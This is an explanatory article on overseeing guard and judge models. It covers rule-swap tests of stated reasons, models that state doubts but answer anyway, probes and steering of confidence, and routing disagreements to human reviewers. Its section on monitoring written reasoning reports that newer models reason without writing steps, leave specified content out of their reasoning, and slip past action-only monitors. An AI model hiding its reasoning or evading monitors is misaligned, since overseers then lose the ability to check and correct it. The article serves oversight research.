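Most people who oversee a guard or judge model see its verdict, and sometimes a reason and a stated confidence, but never its hidden states. In experiments from 2026, one guard named the correct rule but hardly used it, and some models stated doubts about an answer but gave it anyway.

### Reasons that don't affect the verdict

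Some guards take an operator's written rules as input and name the rule that a case breaks. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether operators can take this as evidence that the guard applied the rule, by changing the rules while keeping the cases the same.

In one of their examples, a rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. A second rule swaps the two limits. Two cases each describe an account with a balance of $2,500, one retail and one institutional. The first rule allows simplified checks only on the institutional account, and the second allows them only on the retail account.

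The researchers wrote 200 sets like this, each with two rules and two cases, in eight regulatory fields. Every rule and every case appears once with each answer, so neither predicts the answer alone. An earlier version of the test lacked this protection because it paired each case with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. Probes trained on it reached AUROCs of up to 0.943, possibly just by detecting which kind of rule was present.

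Latent Policy Guard, a guard with 4 billion parameters, received a list containing the broken rule and four rules from other fields. It flagged 182 of 200 violations. The researchers then changed the list and counted how many verdicts changed:

| Change to the list of rules | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Replace the broken rule with one that permits the case | 7.1% |
| Remove the broken rule | 44.5% |
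| Remove all rules | 44.5% |
| Shuffle the list | 7.5% |
| Add more unrelated rules | 2.7% |

A guard that applied the rules would change every verdict in the first three rows and none in the last two. But replacing the broken rule with one that permits the case changed no more verdicts than shuffling the list. The guard still gave the broken rule's correct position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. Since the other four rules came from unrelated fields, it could have found the right one by topic without working out what the rule allowed.

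The researchers also ran other detectors on the 200 sets and counted the sets in which each detector got all four combinations of rule and case right. Flipping a coin for each combination would get all four right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Probes trained on other regulatory cases | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
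| Best probe trained on these sets | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Several detectors did worse than coin flips because a detector that gives a case the same verdict under both rules gets exactly two of the four combinations right in every set. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the operator's rules, so they could not pass. The probes used hidden states from models that had been given the rules, but they still did badly. They extracted little from those states about how the rule applied to the case, so reading hidden states does not fix this failure.

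Only the judge that reasoned in writing did well. Its test covered just 40 sets and one prompt, and the margin of error puts its score between 59% and 85%. The result shows that the task is solvable but gives little evidence of how reliable such judges are in general.

### Acting on stated confidence

An overseer may also want a model to hold back when it is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if its expected score is positive:

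$$c - \lambda(1 - c) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 points, the cutoff is 91% confidence. A model that is 80% confident would lose 1.2 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told general-purpose models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or decline. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and the questions ranged from school math to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty was. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

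Instead of leaving the decision to the models, the researchers then applied the cutoff to the stated confidence themselves and discarded every answer whose confidence fell below it. The table shows scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled to the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, cutoff applied from outside |
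|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | 0.474 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The outside cutoff improved the score of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they had not acted on. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they might be wrong and fail to act on it. But even with the cutoff, every model scored below the zero it would have got by declining every question. The models' stated confidence on this test was also far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.47 for every model, so it understated how often they were wrong.

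Acting in line with stated confidence is also not enough. Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, but it had the worst score once the researchers applied the cutoff.

These were general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier answering exam questions, so the results may not carry over to newer models or to judging. Still, an operator shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "give no verdict if you are unsure". It is safer for the operator to have the judge state its confidence as a number, then calibrate that number on labeled cases and apply the cutoff in software.

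### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model's stated confidence may differ so much from its accuracy because the model represents the two separately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were almost at right angles.

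Two signals can be related even when their probe directions are at right angles. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have weights at right angles but identical outputs. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for random sets. This makes it less likely that one unrepresentative pair of directions explains the result, although sets of directions can have the same problem.

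The relationship between confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. The researchers computed a second pair of directions, one for each, from differences between average hidden states. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between these directions rose to 0.26. When it asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states linked to higher confidence tended to be linked to lower accuracy. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate run.

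Adding the confidence direction to the hidden states changed what the models stated. On math problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without any change, 23% after the researchers subtracted three quarters of a standard-sized step, and 99% after they added the same amount. They used this to bring stated confidence into line with accuracy, in two steps:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model will get the question right, and a curve fitted to labeled examples calibrates the estimate.
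2. The researchers look up how large a step produces that stated confidence on average, and apply it while the model states its confidence.

On math problems, the only dataset on which they tested calibration, this reduced ECE for all three models:

| Model | ECE, unchanged | ECE, steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6 times |
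| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the right information but fail to state it. But steering essentially makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. The comparison omits both the probe's estimate alone and the original stated confidence recalibrated on the same labels, so it's unclear what steering adds. Each figure also averages 50 statements per question, so a user who saw only one statement would get a noisier number. Steering is useful mainly when a well-calibrated number has to appear in the model's own text.

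### Monitoring written reasoning

The judge that passed the rule-swap test was at chance without written reasoning, so in that case the writing probably did much of the work. Overseers of AI agents rely on the same thing when they read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Their term for how well this and other kinds of evidence work is monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

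UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in the newest models. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

One of these properties is a model's need to write in order to reason. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizes AISI's measurements. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit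 instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to go unnoticed by a monitor that saw only their actions.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning contained. By November, other OpenAI researchers were studying what increases that control. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase it. The ability to reason without writing the reasoning out improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for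 chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Better text prediction is a central aim of training, so developers can't easily avoid improving models' ability to reason this way.

Both measures are indirect, as the OpenAI researchers acknowledge. A model that can hide its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on the task and the test.

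Reading the reasoning still helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to it did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Developers may be able to counteract them with extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, which Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. In models without that problem, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe replies.

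The same trend could affect judges. If a future judge can apply a rule correctly in a single token, it will no longer need its written reasoning, and overseers will be less sure that the reasoning explains the verdict. The rule-swap test would still show whether the verdict depends on the rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends monitoring reasoning as one of several layers of defense, and a probe could be another layer.

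### Sending disagreements to a person

An operator with access to hidden states can run a probe alongside a guard and have a person review every case where they disagree. No published study seems to have tested this rule on guards or judges, but a calculation shows what its success depends on.

The guard in the earlier example misses 20 of 100 harmful messages and flags 45 of 900 harmless ones. A probe that makes the same number of errors of each kind would catch 16 of the 20 harmful messages the guard missed if its errors were independent of the guard's, but only 4 if it repeated 80% of the guard's errors.

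| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent for review | 118 | 26 |
| Harmful messages that both miss | 4 | 16 |
| Harmless messages that both flag | 2 | 36 |
| Errors left, if reviewers are always right | 6 | 52 |

The probe is equally accurate in both columns. When it shares the guard's errors, it sends fewer messages for review and leaves far more errors uncorrected, so a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the guard is reliable. An operator should measure how many of the guard's known errors the probe contradicts.

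That share can vary widely. Sandoval and Topcu's probes, for example, caught between 29% and 70% of the harmful items their guards missed.

Both detectors need sensible thresholds before the comparison starts. Otherwise, reviewers would spend their time on errors that a new threshold could have fixed.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases on which guard and probe agree. This is the only way to find errors that the two share, and it keeps the labels representative. In the example with independent errors, 27% of the messages on which guard and probe disagree are harmful, compared with 10% of all messages. An operator who calibrated the guard only on those disagreements would get probabilities that are wrong for normal traffic.

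### Recalibrating and refitting

Labels from an operator's own traffic matter because thresholds transfer badly between fields. Sadhu and colleagues found that a fixed threshold from other fields led to false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% at a detection rate of 95%. The direction a probe learns can also fail to transfer. Probes trained only on safety data were close to chance on compliance cases, as were probes trained only on compliance data when tested on safety cases. The labeled examples should therefore include the kind of violation the operator wants to catch.

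A model update requires another check. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten new labeled pairs on nine models and several fine-tuned versions, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. Refitting therefore needs few labeled pairs, though setting a new threshold may need more than ten.

The tests of stated reasons are also worth repeating after an update. If a guard accepts written rules, an operator can replace each rule with one that permits the case and count how many verdicts change. This test needs only the guard's outputs, and the operator knows the right answers because the new rules determine them.

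### Who can use hidden states

A probe needs labels and access to the model's hidden states. To have that access, an operator in practice has to run an open-weight model or own the model, as Anthropic and Google do with the models they monitor with probes. Sadhu and colleagues therefore describe their probe as suited to a company monitoring its own model but not to outside auditors.

Many more people can examine a classifier's outputs than can probe its internals. A user whose message was blocked can read the stated reason and dispute it. Without the developer's cooperation, a regulator or researcher can submit the same case under two different rules, or compare stated confidence with results. The full reasoning is less accessible. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original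 text, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default.

A probe's score also comes without reasons, so a reviewer who sees 0.83 can't tell which sentence was harmful or which rule it broke, and a blocked user has no reasoning to dispute. A stated reason can help a reviewer even if the verdict doesn't depend on it. Latent Policy Guard identified the right rule more than nine times out of ten, so a reviewer can usually apply the rule it names to the case without much searching.
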